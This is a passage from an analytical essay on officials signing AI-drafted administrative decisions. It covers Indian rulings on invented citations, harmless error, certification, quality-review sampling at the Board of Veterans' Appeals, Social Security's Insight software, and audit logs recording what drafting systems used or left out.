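1. Treat the tool as an assistant that cannot make the decision.
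2. Look up every judgment, statutory provision, rule, circular or notification that it finds in a primary official source before putting it into the order.
3. Where the tool has paraphrased the principle of a judgment, find the original paragraph and reproduce it.
4. Confirm that the judgment is still good law.
5. Consider the judgments the taxpayer cites, and record reasons for finding any of them inapplicable.
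6. Write an order that shows the officer's own legal reasoning and application of mind to the law and the facts.

The second step is an existence check and the third is a support check. Copying out the original paragraph is tedious, but it lets the taxpayer compare the quotation with the judgment without asking the officer. It would have exposed the problem with *NKAS Service*, where the real paragraph favoured the other side. The steps are much vaguer about the record check. An officer must apply his mind to the facts, but no step as specific as the third requires him to cite the document behind each fact, so documents like KMG's 100 pages could be overlooked again.

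The High Court copied the instructions into its own order and warned that any violation would be contempt of court, which gives an internal circular unusual force. But a court will normally learn of a violation only if the officer cites something false. An officer who pastes in a model's citation to a real and relevant judgment without opening it has broken the rules, but his order looks the same as one from an officer who read the judgment.

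### The Supreme Court's zero tolerance

India's Supreme Court was meanwhile moving towards a stricter rule for the whole country. In January 2026 the Andhra Pradesh High Court heard a property dispute in which a trial court had relied on invented judgments. The High Court recognised them as AI-generated and gave a warning, but upheld the trial court's decision on the merits. Saxena (2026), in *SC*, reports that in February the Supreme Court declared that relying on invented judgments was misconduct rather than an error, and asked the government's senior lawyers to help it consider the consequences.

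The Court ruled on 2 July, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu & Kashmir Bank*. The Indian Express' *‘Catastrophic’* reports that a company law tribunal and the appeal tribunal reviewing its decision had both cited non-existent judgments. The Court set both orders aside. It held that such a decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that courts must set it aside if even "an iota" of fake material entered the process, whether or not this directly affected the result.

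The Court applied the rule to a government department two months later. A customs official in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees for allegedly passing off natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones, and the Gujarat High Court had upheld the penalty in January. Gadiya told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles the official had cited. *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India & Anr* (Datta, 2026) records that the two judges then looked up the citations themselves. Some authorities did not exist, some had fake references, and some were real but did not contain the principle the official attributed to them. The judges did not consider whether the diamonds were natural. They set aside the penalty and the High Court's decision, and sent the case to a different official of the same rank.

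These rulings bind tax and customs officers, but they don't explain how to check a citation. The closest thing to a national code is the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), which covers courts, tribunals and statutory commissions. The draft was open for comment until 20 June, and the Court still described it as unfinished in September. Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* notes that the draft names no body to supervise adjudication inside government departments, where the customs official worked. The article recommends that officers trace each authority to an authenticated database, compare the relevant paragraph with the point it is meant to support, and record their use of AI and the checks they made.

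Another case came in early November, when the Bombay High Court quashed a customs order against Quanta Logistics for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments. Joshi, in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, reports that the customs department agreed to the quashing. Jha (2026), in *AI-Generated Judgments*, reports that a new decision is due within eight weeks.

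### Must a right result be redone?

A court that quashes a decision cancels its legal effect and usually remands the case, which means sending it back to be decided again. The second decision may be the same as the first, so many legal systems have a doctrine of harmless error, under which a court leaves a decision alone if the mistake made no difference. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the US Supreme Court placed the burden of showing harm on the person who challenges the decision. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. Canadian courts can decline to send a case back when only one result is possible. The Indian rule on invented authorities has no exception for harmless errors.

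Suppose Ms Lund's diary does show 28 hours of care a week, the law requires 35, and the refusal also cites a judgment that does not exist. She is still not entitled to the allowance. A new hearing would take time the agency could spend on someone who is, and she may spend months hoping for money she will not get. The Buckeye Trust waited more than thirteen months between the first dismissal of its appeal and the second.

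The Indian rule can also hurt people who won. Suppose an adjudicator grants Ms Lund the allowance in a decision with one invented citation, and her diary shows 38 hours. If the agency appeals, it could have the award set aside even though she qualifies. The Supreme Court was dealing with litigants who had lost and may not have considered winners like her, but its wording covers them. An adjudicator who fears the rule can also avoid it by citing nothing. Many visa refusals already contain little more than a stock sentence, and zero tolerance for false authorities would give their writers no reason to cite real ones.

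The best argument for redoing the case is that the court often cannot tell whether the result was right, because the only account of the facts and the law may be the one it has just found unreliable. In *KMG Wires*, the officer who cited three non-existent decisions had also missed a reply in the file. A judge who excused the citations because the tax was probably due would have been relying on an assessment that overlooked this evidence. The judge could study the evidence herself, but she would then be making the first proper decision in the case, and the taxpayer would have lost one of the two stages the law provides.

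Remands also give agencies an incentive to check their drafts, because a remand makes the agency reconsider the case. If an agency can instead delete the false citations and keep the result, as KMG's assessors tried to do with their correcting order, unchecked drafting has almost no consequences for it. Most people will never discover the problem, and those who do will get the same refusal with the false citations removed.

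A fixed rule in either direction seems wrong for benefit and visa cases, because both sides have good arguments. A court could presume that an invented authority requires a new decision, and let the agency rebut this by pointing to a document and a legal rule that settle the matter without it. The 28-hour diary would rebut the presumption for Ms Lund's refusal. The department's evidence about KMG's supplier would not, because the supplier's 100 pages supported the opposite conclusion and nobody had weighed them. The burden would fall on the agency, which has the file and made the mistake. Judge Grant's approach in *Horvath* was close to this, since the invention there concerned the question that decided the case.

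### Should adjudicators certify their authorities?

Mondaq reports that the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to immigration decisions, changed its claim form for judicial review after a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. A lawyer must now confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every authority cited exists, can be found with the reference given, and supports the point. A lawyer who signs but has cited a false authority should expect the tribunal to report them to their professional regulator.

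In one of the two cases the tribunal used to explain the change, a trainee had drafted the claim and a qualified lawyer had signed it. The tribunal thought it did not matter how the false citations had got into the claim. It added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citation through is probably more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check his own work, because he has also failed the junior. An adjudicator who signs a staff writer's draft is in much the same position as that supervisor.

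There seems to be little reason for an official to have a weaker duty to check citations than a lawyer does. An opponent and a judge can catch a lawyer's false citation before it harms anyone, but an official's takes effect when the decision letter goes out, often to someone without a lawyer. Checking would add only modest work in mass adjudication. Routine decisions cite few authorities and tend to cite the same ones, so an agency could verify a standard legal paragraph once and recheck it when the law changes.

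But the promise only matters if breaking it has consequences. The lawyer answers to a regulator outside his firm, whereas in *Gadiya* the Supreme Court left any discipline to the authority that had appointed the customs official. A certificate printed on 300,000 letters could also soon become boilerplate, and Kémy Adé's refusal already carried an assurance that an officer had verified the generated content. A certificate might still help an American claimant who wants to question an official under *Overton Park*, because a plainly false certificate looks more like improper behaviour than an unread draft does.

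The certificate also covers only the law, so it would not have helped Adé. To protect applicants like her, an adjudicator would have to certify the facts too and cite the page of the file where each one appears.

### Decisions that nobody challenges

This approach depends on someone bringing the decision to court and looking up what it cites. In three of the Indian tax cases, the taxpayer or the taxpayer's lawyer did so. Gadiya had billions of rupees at stake. An applicant for a small allowance may have no lawyer or access to a legal database, and may not suspect that an official letter could cite a judgment that does not exist.

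Appeals do not reliably catch the problem either. The authority that heard Faiz Enterprise's appeal ruled against it, the Gujarat High Court upheld Gadiya's penalty, and the appeal tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* itself cited non-existent judgments. The Supreme Court's order in *Gadiya* does not mention whether anyone had raised the false citations in the High Court, so the judges there may have assumed that the customs official's citations were real.

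Published counts of fake citations are therefore low, and they mostly cover citations submitted by lawyers and litigants, not those written by adjudicators. Western Standard reports a Canadian study that found 132 cases over two years. The study calls this "a conservative floor, not a ceiling", because it could include a case only if an adjudicator had spotted the fake citation and mentioned it in a published decision. People without lawyers accounted for 108 of the cases and lawyers for the other 24, so none were attributed to adjudicators. The method would rarely find an adjudicator's own fake citation, because an adjudicator who noticed one in her draft would presumably have removed it.

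The British figures also mostly concern litigants and lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 entries by late October 2026, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025. He provisionally attributes 64 per cent to people representing themselves and 18 per cent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. Neither count measures how often officials sign decisions that cite invented law.

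Suppose an agency issues 100,000 refusals and 2,000 of them cite a judgment that does not exist. If one in twenty refused applicants goes to court, about 100 of the 2,000 refusals will reach a judge. If lawyers look up the cited judgments in half of those cases, the public will learn of 50. Challenged decisions aren't a random sample, so nobody could estimate the 2,000 from the 50. The other 1,950 people would still have a refusal that the Indian Supreme Court would not regard as a decision.

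## The view that agencies should re-examine samples of decisions

Suppose again that an agency issues 100,000 refusals and 2,000 of them cite a judgment that does not exist. If the agency picked 1,000 refusals at random and looked up every judgment in them, it would probably find about 20 that cite an invented one. It could then estimate that 2 per cent of all its refusals do so, without waiting for anyone to appeal. Supporters of quality review want agencies to do this routinely.

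The idea dates to at least 1973, when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on their procedures, recommended that benefit agencies collect statistics on the quality of their decisions. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote the supporting report. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report, restates and updates his case for sampling. Mashaw argued that sampling costs less than checking every decision, and that a good sample shows patterns, so an agency can tell an isolated mistake from one that its own procedures keep producing. He also saw a drawback in checking everything, because an agency that corrects each mistake individually has less reason to remove the cause.

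Supporters also make a constitutional argument. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is due depends partly on the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive them of something. Because that risk belongs to a procedure an agency uses many times, Ho and colleagues (2021) read the case as protecting the accuracy of the whole system, which an agency cannot protect without measuring it. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) apply similar reasoning to American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that due process must cover how courts organise themselves to decide accurately at scale, as well as the opportunities open to litigants who can use them.

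An accuracy rate of 98 per cent does not help Ms Lund if her refusal is among the other 2 per cent. Supporters of re-examining samples would keep her right to appeal, and they also want the agency to look for people in her position who never appeal.

### What appeals leave out

The decisions examined on appeal are not a representative sample, because the losing party chooses which decisions to appeal and usually picks those with a good chance of success. Many people with strong cases lack the lawyer, money or stamina to appeal. In immigration cases, detention also affects whether a person appeals, however flawed the order may be. Mistaken grants of benefits rarely come up on appeal, because the recipient has no reason to complain and in many schemes nobody else may appeal.

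Suppose two offices each issue 1,000 wrong refusals a year. One is in a city with a free legal clinic, and 200 of its wrong refusals reach a court. The other is in a rural area without a clinic, and only 10 do. If the agency judged offices by counting reversals, the city office would look twenty times worse.

Appeals also take years, and agencies don't always learn from them. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had noticed that courts kept returning its judges' decisions for largely the same reasons, and that these returns had not changed the judges' behaviour much. Still, a cluster of successful appeals can be a useful warning. The 2021 report by Ho and colleagues describes how the Board of Veterans' Appeals noticed that decisions citing one particular precedent came back unusually often, and issued training on how to apply it.

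### Who reviews whose work

*Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) notes that disability hearings and patent examination differ too much for one review design to suit both. Reviewers have to know the subject, but people who know it well often work with or for the adjudicators they review. Some agencies use supervisors as reviewers, and others use a separate team. Colleagues can also review one another, which is cheaper and may make criticism easier to accept, but a group that shares a misunderstanding of the law will approve decisions that contain it.

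In 2018 about 1,500 Social Security judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases, or roughly two per judge per working day. The agency reviews decisions at several stages. Staff in its regional offices draw random samples of unfinished cases and check whether the draft decision follows agency policy and whether the evidence supports it. The Appeals Council, the agency's internal appeal body, also samples decisions after judges issue them. If the Council acts within 60 days, it can correct an award before the agency starts paying.

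An agency that wants to find unverified reasoning should review the work of its staff writers as well as its judges. A judge is supposed to catch the mistakes in a draft, but may not have time. If reviewers see only the signed decision, they may learn that a mistake got through but not where it began. The judge may also dismiss the criticism, believing that improvement is hopeless when the drafts are poor. The 2021 report by Ho and colleagues mentions an agency that sent its error memos to the judge but not to the staff attorneys, who therefore couldn't learn from them.

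Comparing drafts with the signed decisions could also help show whether judges checked the drafts. If 90 of 100 errors in a set of drafts remained in the signed decisions, the judges may still have read the drafts and agreed with the errors, particularly if the errors concerned a difficult point of law. But if the errors were wrong dates or another claimant's earnings, it would be hard to believe that the judges had compared the drafts with the files.

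ACUS took a step in this direction in January 2026 by recommending that agencies track how many decisions adjudicators and support staff each write, and how long they take to review files and issue decisions (Recommendation 2026-3, in *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026). The recommendation draws on a study of 15 adjudication offices in nine agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Agency Adjudication Offices*. These figures would not show who drafted Ms Lund's refusal. To find that out, an agency needs the record that the 2021 report recommends for every case, which names the adjudicator and the staff who helped.

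### What counts as an error

Many programmes count an error only if it would probably lead a court to overturn the decision or send it back. Adjudicators can understand and respect this standard because it comes from outside the agency. But it can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right result, such as a correct refusal that cites an invented judgment. If the same paragraph is reused, it could lead to the refusal of somebody who qualifies. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend, in their 2021 report, reviewing the outcome, the reasoning and the earlier steps, such as how thoroughly the agency gathered evidence.

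Reviewers also need a consistent way to record what they find. The Appeals Council mapped the issues that judges must consider in 2,000 types of decision, then listed 156 specific errors under ten headings and gave each error a code. The codes let the agency draw "heat maps" showing which errors clustered in which offices. Some persistent errors came from ambiguous policy, which the agency could clarify for everybody at once.

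Published error rates are hard to interpret without knowing what they count. In US unemployment insurance, states re-investigate random samples of refusals as well as payments. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, also samples both. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. That rate is alarming, but it also counts any household that earned too much to qualify and received a defective letter, so it doesn't show that nearly half of the refused households qualified for help.

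### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether quality review works comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has refused benefits, mostly disability compensation. In 1998 the Board set up a programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back. For about fifteen years the Board chose at random which decisions to review, so researchers could measure the effect of review by comparing reviewed decisions with the rest.

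The decisions to be reviewed were selected at random, so anyone with the case records could have compared what happened afterwards to the reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

The programme picked about 5 per cent of the judges' draft decisions. Experienced staff attorneys read each one before the Board issued it. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo suggesting a correction. If the memos worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have returned fewer of them.

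Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, made the comparison using data on nearly 600,000 cases. One co-author, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. The team found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Even decisions that reviewers had found free of error were about as likely to be appealed as unreviewed ones, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the co-authors.

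The most likely reason is that the reviewers objected to very little. They were supposed to look for mistakes that would lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back, but they became more lenient without any formal change to the standard. Among decisions that both the reviewers and the court examined, the reviewers found defective reasons only one sixth as often as the court did.

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94 per cent for 2018, which means reviewers objected to about 60 drafts in every 1,000. Suppose veterans appeal 80 of every 1,000 decisions and the court returns 60 of those 80. If the court would have returned the flawed drafts at the same rate as the rest, and the judges fix every one, it will return about 56 decisions instead of 60. On these rough figures, the reviewers would have to find far more of the errors before the programme could make much difference.

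SIEPR also reports that when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had called error-free, the court reversed or returned three quarters of them. This doesn't show that three quarters of all the "error-free" decisions were defective. The school's point about appeals applies here too, because veterans and their lawyers chose those cases after seeing something wrong. The main comparison avoids this problem because veterans chose appeals from both groups in the same way.

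The researchers think the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board published accuracy rates of 91 to 95 per cent and cited them to Congress, so a reviewer who found more errors made the agency look worse. Ames told Stanford News, in *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), that some of the Board's best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". The Board's output rose from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. One judge told the researchers that he now signed decisions he would never have signed in earlier years, and that he could have integrity or keep his job, but an accuracy rate of 94 per cent did not reflect this.

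The study shows that an agency can choose its sample properly and still get a misleading result if it controls the definition of an error and benefits from a low count. The random sample was still useful, because it allowed outsiders to discover that the programme had failed.

### The Board since the study

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined the programme again a few years later. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) reports that the Board was reviewing about 137 drafts a month under its old appeals system and 164 under the system that replaced it in 2019. In the 2022 financial year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new system, or 8.1 per cent. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that system might have contained errors.

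The Board could not say how many of those errors reached veterans, because judges were free to ignore the reviewers and it did not monitor whether the judges made the corrections. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work.

The definition of an error remained narrow. Reviewers looked only for mistakes they considered "undebatable", and they could send the judge a memo only if their chief and most of the team agreed. They corrected minor mistakes, such as wrong dates or biographical details, without counting them as errors. That may be fair to a judge who made a typing mistake, but a wrong biographical detail can also be a sign that somebody pasted in text from another veteran's decision, so a programme meant to find unread drafts should at least record it.

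By June 2024 the Board had begun requiring its judges to answer reviewers' feedback in writing, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. This should make a memo harder to ignore, though a written reply doesn't guarantee that the decision is corrected. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that the court still returns about 80 per cent of the Board decisions it reviews. In the years GAO examined, about three quarters of the court's reasons for returning decisions concerned inadequate explanations. Board officials consider the standard for explanations subjective, and in many cases VA's lawyers agree to the return in mediation, before any judge has looked at the case. When they agree, however, VA generally acknowledges a mistake or accepts that it needs more information.

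Staff also still face pressure to produce decisions. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* describes a survey in which about 97 per cent of Board attorneys said that new quotas had made factual or legal errors more likely. The attorneys' union commissioned the survey, which measured opinions rather than error rates. But one attorney described a change that reviewers could look for. Staff were sending cases back after finding the first mistake and leaving any others for somebody else, because a full review would take time they needed to meet their quota.

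### Bellmon and the limits on reviewing judges

Board officials told GAO that they look only for undebatable errors because reviewers must respect the judges' discretion. Respect for discretion can be a convenient excuse for a low error count, but American agencies have good reason to be careful about overriding judges.

In 1980 Congress told Social Security to review more of its judges' decisions, in a provision named after Senator Henry Bellmon. The agency began by targeting judges who granted benefits unusually often. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court in Washington criticised the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". The court suspected the agency wanted fewer awards and not necessarily better decisions. The lawsuits and the political reaction eventually ended the programme.

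A high award rate can be a reason to look for errors, but it is not itself an error. The 2021 report by Ho and colleagues cites two judges in the same hearing office, with the same population of claimants, one of whom granted 89 per cent of claims and the other 19 per cent. At least one of them was probably misapplying the law, but we cannot tell which from the percentages. An agency that reviews only the generous judge's decisions assumes that this judge is the one in error, and other judges will notice that refusing claims is safer.

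The federal appeals court in New York heard a related complaint in *Nash v. Bowen* (1989). Simon Nash, a Social Security judge, objected to the agency's reviews of judges' work, its production goals and its attention to how often judges granted benefits. Earlier in the same dispute, the court had recognised that judges have "a qualified right of decisional independence". In 1989 it upheld the agency's measures, but warned that coercing judges into granting fewer claims would violate that independence. An agency may therefore check whether judges followed the law and its policies, but it may not use the checks to pressure them to refuse a particular share of claims.

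Social Security's present rules address this by having the Appeals Council select cases at random and by their issues and facts, but not by the identity of the judge or the office. The Council could, for example, pull decisions about back injuries that rest on a particular kind of medical evidence. A judge who often mishandles that evidence may have many decisions in the sample, but only because of the issues and facts in her cases.

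This is a good but incomplete answer to Bellmon. An agency could still choose issues that arise mostly in awards, or review only the awards on those issues. It could reasonably defend doing so because almost nobody appeals an award. It would be safer to sample both awards and refusals and publish how many of each the reviewers found wrong. Judges may also take more care over the issues they expect reviewers to select, and less over the rest.

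Social Security's Appeals Council staff sometimes conduct a "focused review" of an individual judge's work if the Council returns many of the judge's decisions or other data look unusual. They do this after the decisions are final, so the review can lead to training but cannot change what a claimant receives. Judges can challenge the Council's criticisms. If a judge and the Council member who returned a case still disagree, two managers from each side try to settle the matter, and a successful challenge counts in the judge's quality statistics. These challenges matter for accuracy as well as morale, because reviewers also make mistakes.

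These limits should not stop an agency from looking for unverified reasoning. A reviewer can check Ms Lund's diary to see where the 28-hour figure came from without deciding how generous the judge should be.

### Social Security's error-flagging software

Sampling leaves most decisions unread, but software can check some features of all of them. The Social Security Administration developed a program called Insight, which analyses the text of a draft decision and can raise more than 30 "quality flags". Adjudicators can upload a draft before they issue it, and Appeals Council staff use the flags when they review a case.

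Insight can run simple automated checks, such as whether a federal regulation cited in a draft exists. Other flags compare parts of the draft with each other. For example, a decision might find that a claimant cannot stand for more than an hour a day, then conclude that he can work as a security guard on foot patrol. Insight is meant to flag contradictions like this, which an adjudicator can easily miss when the two passages are ten pages apart.

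The agency found that processing times improved and errors fell where staff adopted Insight. But nobody had evaluated the software rigorously, and in 2019 the agency's inspector general recommended that the agency develop measures of its effect. The more careful writers may have adopted it first, and their decisions might have been better anyway. The Board's experience suggests a better test, which would select drafts at random to go through the software and have reviewers compare all the drafts with the files without knowing which had been selected.

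According to the 2021 report by Ho and colleagues, Insight works only from the text of the draft. It therefore cannot perform a record check. The report suggests that future tools could search the claimant's file and point the adjudicator to the relevant pages. That would make checking faster, though someone would still have to read them.

Using the same program for writing and for review can also make the measured error rate misleading. Writers will learn to remove whatever the program flags, so reviewers who rely on the same flags will find fewer errors even if the mistakes it cannot detect are as common as before. To measure those mistakes, the agency would still need people to compare a random sample of signed decisions with their files before looking at the flags.

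## The view that the drafting process must leave a record

A reviewer who compares Ms Lund's refusal with her care diary can see that 28 hours is the wrong figure, but not whether the adjudicator looked at the diary before signing. Checking happens at a particular time, so some people want proof of it to come from records that an agency's systems create while the adjudicator is working.

The adjudicator's later testimony is a poor substitute for a log, because if she usually opens the diary, she may honestly believe she did so in a case where she did not. A log also avoids part of the difficulty in the *Morgan* cases, since an auditor can read it without asking the adjudicator about her thinking.

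Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took the idea from administrative law, where courts mostly review whether an official followed a lawful process rather than the merits of the decision. They wanted organisations to keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its decisions. But they left the format of those records to later guidance, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out.

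### What the record should contain

Several recent designs specify what the record should contain. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists the system's identity, the time, the input, the output and the operator. It also treats a log as deficient if nobody can link it to the version of the system that produced the output. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) keeps the machine's draft, the person's final version and the reason for each change. An auditor of benefit decisions would also want to know which documents went into the draft and which ones the adjudicator opened.

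Suppose that Ms Lund's diary has six pages. The first five cover Monday to Friday and add up to 28 hours, and the sixth covers the weekend and adds another ten. The law requires 35 hours, so she qualifies. A language model drafts a refusal anyway, and an adjudicator signs it. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Ms Lund's record | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A caseworker's request at 10:02 for "a refusal, under 35 hours" | The outcome came before the reasons, so the auditor should ask who chose it |
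| Tool and model version | Drafting tool 4.2 and the model's version number | Which other decisions may have the same fault |
| Documents retrieved | Application form, diary pages 1 to 5, a summary of *Marsh* | The model never received the weekend hours |
| Documents left out | Diary page 6, with the code "length limit" | Why the total is ten hours short |
| First draft | A refusal that gives 28 hours | The error was there before the adjudicator saw the text |
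| Sources opened | Diary page 1, for 25 seconds | She did not use the system to open page 6 or the judgment |
| Edits | "Mrs" changed to "Ms" | She altered the text and left the figure alone |
| Final version and sign-off | Her signature at 10:16, two minutes after she opened the draft | Who is responsible, and the most time she can have spent on the draft |

The auditor can be confident that the error arose because the tool cut off the last page, and that 28 is the weekday total. The agency can then search for every refusal that version 4.2 drafted from a diary of more than five pages. Errors from a language model may have a version number and a missing page in common, even though they seldom contain the same sentence for anyone to search for.

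The auditor should be more careful in drawing conclusions about the adjudicator. If the diary can be seen only in the electronic file, the adjudicator cannot have confirmed the weekly total, because she never opened page 6. But if the office also keeps paper files, she may have read the diary at her desk. She may also know *Marsh* well from earlier cases, which the log of her other decisions might show.

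The record doesn't establish whether the adjudicator read page 1 during those 25 seconds, or whether she thought about the nights that the diary leaves out. Even if it had shown all six pages open for four minutes, she could have been reading carefully or talking on the phone with the diary on the screen. A log is therefore much better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. The log is still worth having, because without it Ms Lund would struggle to show that the adjudicator never opened the evidence.

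Agencies may be tempted to leave prompts out of the record because they look like trivial office messages. Ascher and Lewis argue that an American agency that relies on a language model to make a rule must explain how it prompted the model and validated the output. If a court extended that duty to individual decisions, an agency that had discarded its prompts could not comply. Adjudicators' edits are also useful in bulk. *CHAP* separates edits that keep the underlying decision from edits that replace it. If adjudicators keep rewriting the same paragraph without changing the result, the template is probably unclear, which is a less serious problem than a tool whose results they keep reversing.

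An auditor also has to trust that nobody changed the record afterwards. *Traccia* (2026) presents a design for a logging platform that records who approved each output and stores a cryptographic hash of each input and output, which is a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the text. An auditor can use the hash to detect changes to what the system captured, provided that whoever made them could not also replace the hash, but cannot use it to detect an entry that was false from the start.

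### What a log costs, and whom it exposes

Basic logging is cheap to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a software team that set up an open-source logging tool for its language-model features in about 32 person-hours over two working days. The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system, but not which person. Recording individuals would have meant changing how users log in, and it raised privacy concerns. An agency would also have to connect the log to its case files, which may sit in several old databases, and this would probably be most of the cost.

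Somebody then has to read the logs. If an agency issues 300,000 decisions a year and an auditor spends twenty minutes on the log for each decision in a random 1 per cent sample, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about seven months for one person. That is a small amount of work for a large agency, though the audit would not find every unread draft.

Privacy is a harder problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a detailed log can expose private records and employees' actions to developers or auditors who have no need to see them. It calls for limits on what logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and for a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. In Ms Lund's case, an auditor needs page numbers and times and can consult the diary in the original file, so the log does not need to include a copy of the diary.

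The adjudicator has a privacy interest too. A manager who can see that she spends nine minutes on a diary when her colleagues spend four may press her to speed up, and the log would then cause unverified reasoning. Agencies could reduce this risk by giving auditors, but not line managers, access to the logs.

### A dossier for each drafting system

Two proposals from 2026 would extend the record beyond the single file. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, who teaches government and policy at Johns Hopkins University, proposes requiring a "Model and System Dossier" whenever an American agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's purpose, data, tests, monitoring and changes, and name the responsible officials. It could also state whether a person reviews every output and whether reviewers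 use their discretion in practice. The dossier would be part of the official record, so a litigant could challenge a decision by pointing to a gap in it.

Caputo would also require agencies to take new procedural steps when a model changes materially. Suppose that version 4.2 is the first to cut off long diaries, and that refusals of the carer's allowance rise from 30 to 36 per cent. The 35-hour rule is unchanged, but carers who keep long diaries now face a stricter one in practice. Under Caputo's test, an agency would check whether an update changes the outcomes, the factors that drive them, the effect on particular groups, or the basic structure of the model. For a material change, but not for a small adjustment, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact.

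In return, agencies would get "deference to audit". A court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored the system and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw.

The dossier adds fairly little time per decision, because one dossier serves every decision that the system drafts. If it takes 5,000 hours to prepare and the system drafts 200,000 refusals, it adds a minute and a half to each. Frequent updates would increase this. Caputo accepts that his plan fails if the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, since the dossier would then be another layer of the paperwork he criticises. Proposals for new procedure rarely come with such a clear test, though applying it would require several years of real dossiers.

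The dossier would contain little about individual claimants, although an agency comparing effects on different groups needs to know who belongs to each. Vendors' trade secrets are likely to be a bigger obstacle. Caputo would let courts and the challengers' experts see confidential material under a protective order.

The proposal is weakest against empty form-filling. An agency could earn the presumption for a well-tested system even while Ms Lund's adjudicator opens only one page in six. The audit is evidence about the program, but it is little evidence of whether anyone checked a particular draft. A dossier on AI systems also would not cover reasons that came from a staff writer or an old template. Caputo does suggest random audits of how fast officials approve a system's recommendations and how often they reject them, which are more relevant to whether officials check the drafts.

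### A record of what the system left out

After a rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors of Tang China used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military documents because the regular civil service was too slow. These messengers gradually gained the authority to show the emperor some reports and withhold others. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses this history to argue that whoever selects and drafts the papers can end up governing while someone else keeps the formal power to decide. A program that chooses which documents a language model receives is in a similar position to the messengers.

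Niu's main remedy is an audit of "negative provenance", meaning a record of what a system found and did not use. For each important output, the system would produce an evidence bundle listing the material that reached the model, the candidates retrieved but ranked too low, and the passages cut for length. Each exclusion would carry a standard code for the reason, such as redundancy, age or length. In a welfare case, the bundle would also cover the data sources and personal details behind the case record. Without such a list, the record of Ms Lund's refusal would omit page 6, as the refusal itself did.

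The bundle covers only what the system found. If a clerk had scanned page 6 into another claimant's file, the bundle would have no entry for it, and only someone who knew what Ms Lund had sent in could notice that it was missing.

A program can generate the list with almost no effort, but one search may return hundreds of candidates, and nobody is going to read them for 200,000 refusals. The lists are more useful when examined across many cases. An auditor could pull every case in which the system cut a claimant's own evidence for length, which is the kind of pattern Niu hopes reviewers will find.

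Rejected candidates may include other people's files or medical reports that have no bearing on the claim. Niu would therefore log short descriptions and relevance scores instead of disclosing the documents indiscriminately. Even a document's title can reveal a psychiatric assessment, so access to the log would have to be restricted. The reason codes could also become boilerplate, because the program that drops a page also assigns the code and might mark every page as redundant. An auditor would have to open a sample of the excluded pages to check the codes.

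Niu's statistics do little to support the remedy. They cover ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, and suggest that as a country's online public services improved, an AI failure there became less likely to appear in a public database of incidents. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and Niu acknowledges that fewer public failures may mean the systems are safer. The figures also provide no evidence on whether an auditor with an evidence bundle would catch more errors.

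### What the law requires

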